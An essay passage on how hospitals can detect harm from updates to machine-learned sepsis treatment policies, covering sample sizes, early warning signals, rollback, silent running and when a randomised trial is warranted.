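Harm shows up slowly in death rates. At a hospital that treats 1,000 sepsis patients a year and normally loses 30% of them, chance alone can move the annual death rate by almost three percentage points either way. If an update raised mortality by one point, it would typically take about 8,400 patients, or more than eight years, for the increase to reach two standard errors. Twenty such hospitals together would need about five months, if nothing else affected their death rates. A comparison with patients who receive usual care over the same period avoids that assumption, but it needs about 16,800 patients in each group because both death rates have to be estimated.

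Other signals appear sooner. A hospital can track how often the policy leaves very low blood pressure untreated, how often clinicians reject its advice and how often its inputs are missing or late. Sabounchi and colleagues also recommend monitoring a neural network's internal summaries of each patient, which can shift and make a policy unreliable even when its input measurements look stable.

The FDA asks developers whether they have criteria and a plan for returning to a previous version. For a treatment policy, the safest choice is usually the last version that did well in a trial. That version may be outdated if the hospital has since changed its drugs, equipment or record system. Running it alongside the new one, without acting on its recommendations, would show whether it still works and how many patients' treatment would change if the hospital went back to it.

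### Should every update need a trial?

The best argument for requiring a trial every time is that records cannot rule out confounding, however many patients they cover. Retraining that a developer might describe as routine maintenance can also change most of a policy's advice. Gottesman and colleagues found that repeating the same learning process from a different random starting point can be enough to do this. A trial would test the new advice directly, and its cost would discourage updates that serve only the company.

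The main argument against requiring a trial for every update is the number of patients needed. Ruling out one extra death per 100 patients takes a trial of about 88,000, so a developer could not run one for several updates a year. Many updates would be out of date before their trials ended. Delay can also cause harm. If a hospital discovers that a policy sometimes recommends no treatment for dangerously low blood pressure, patients should not have to wait years for the correction. A strict rule might even discourage developers from fixing known faults.

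It seems reasonable to require a trial for the first version of any policy that makes life-threatening decisions, and for later versions that change the reward, the range of treatments or the kind of patient. A trial should also be required once the total share of patients whose advice has changed since the last trial passes an agreed limit. Urgent corrections could go ahead without a trial after review and silent running, but they would still count towards the total because even a cautious change can do harm. For example, a filter that blocks high vasopressor doses could withhold treatment from the few patients who need such doses.

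Hospitals that expect frequent updates could make randomisation part of normal use. They could alternate by month between usual care and the current version of the policy, as the hospitals in Utah and Idaho did with their two vasopressin strategies. No single version would be used on enough patients to reveal a small loss, but the comparison with usual care would continue across versions, so a gradual decline would eventually become visible.
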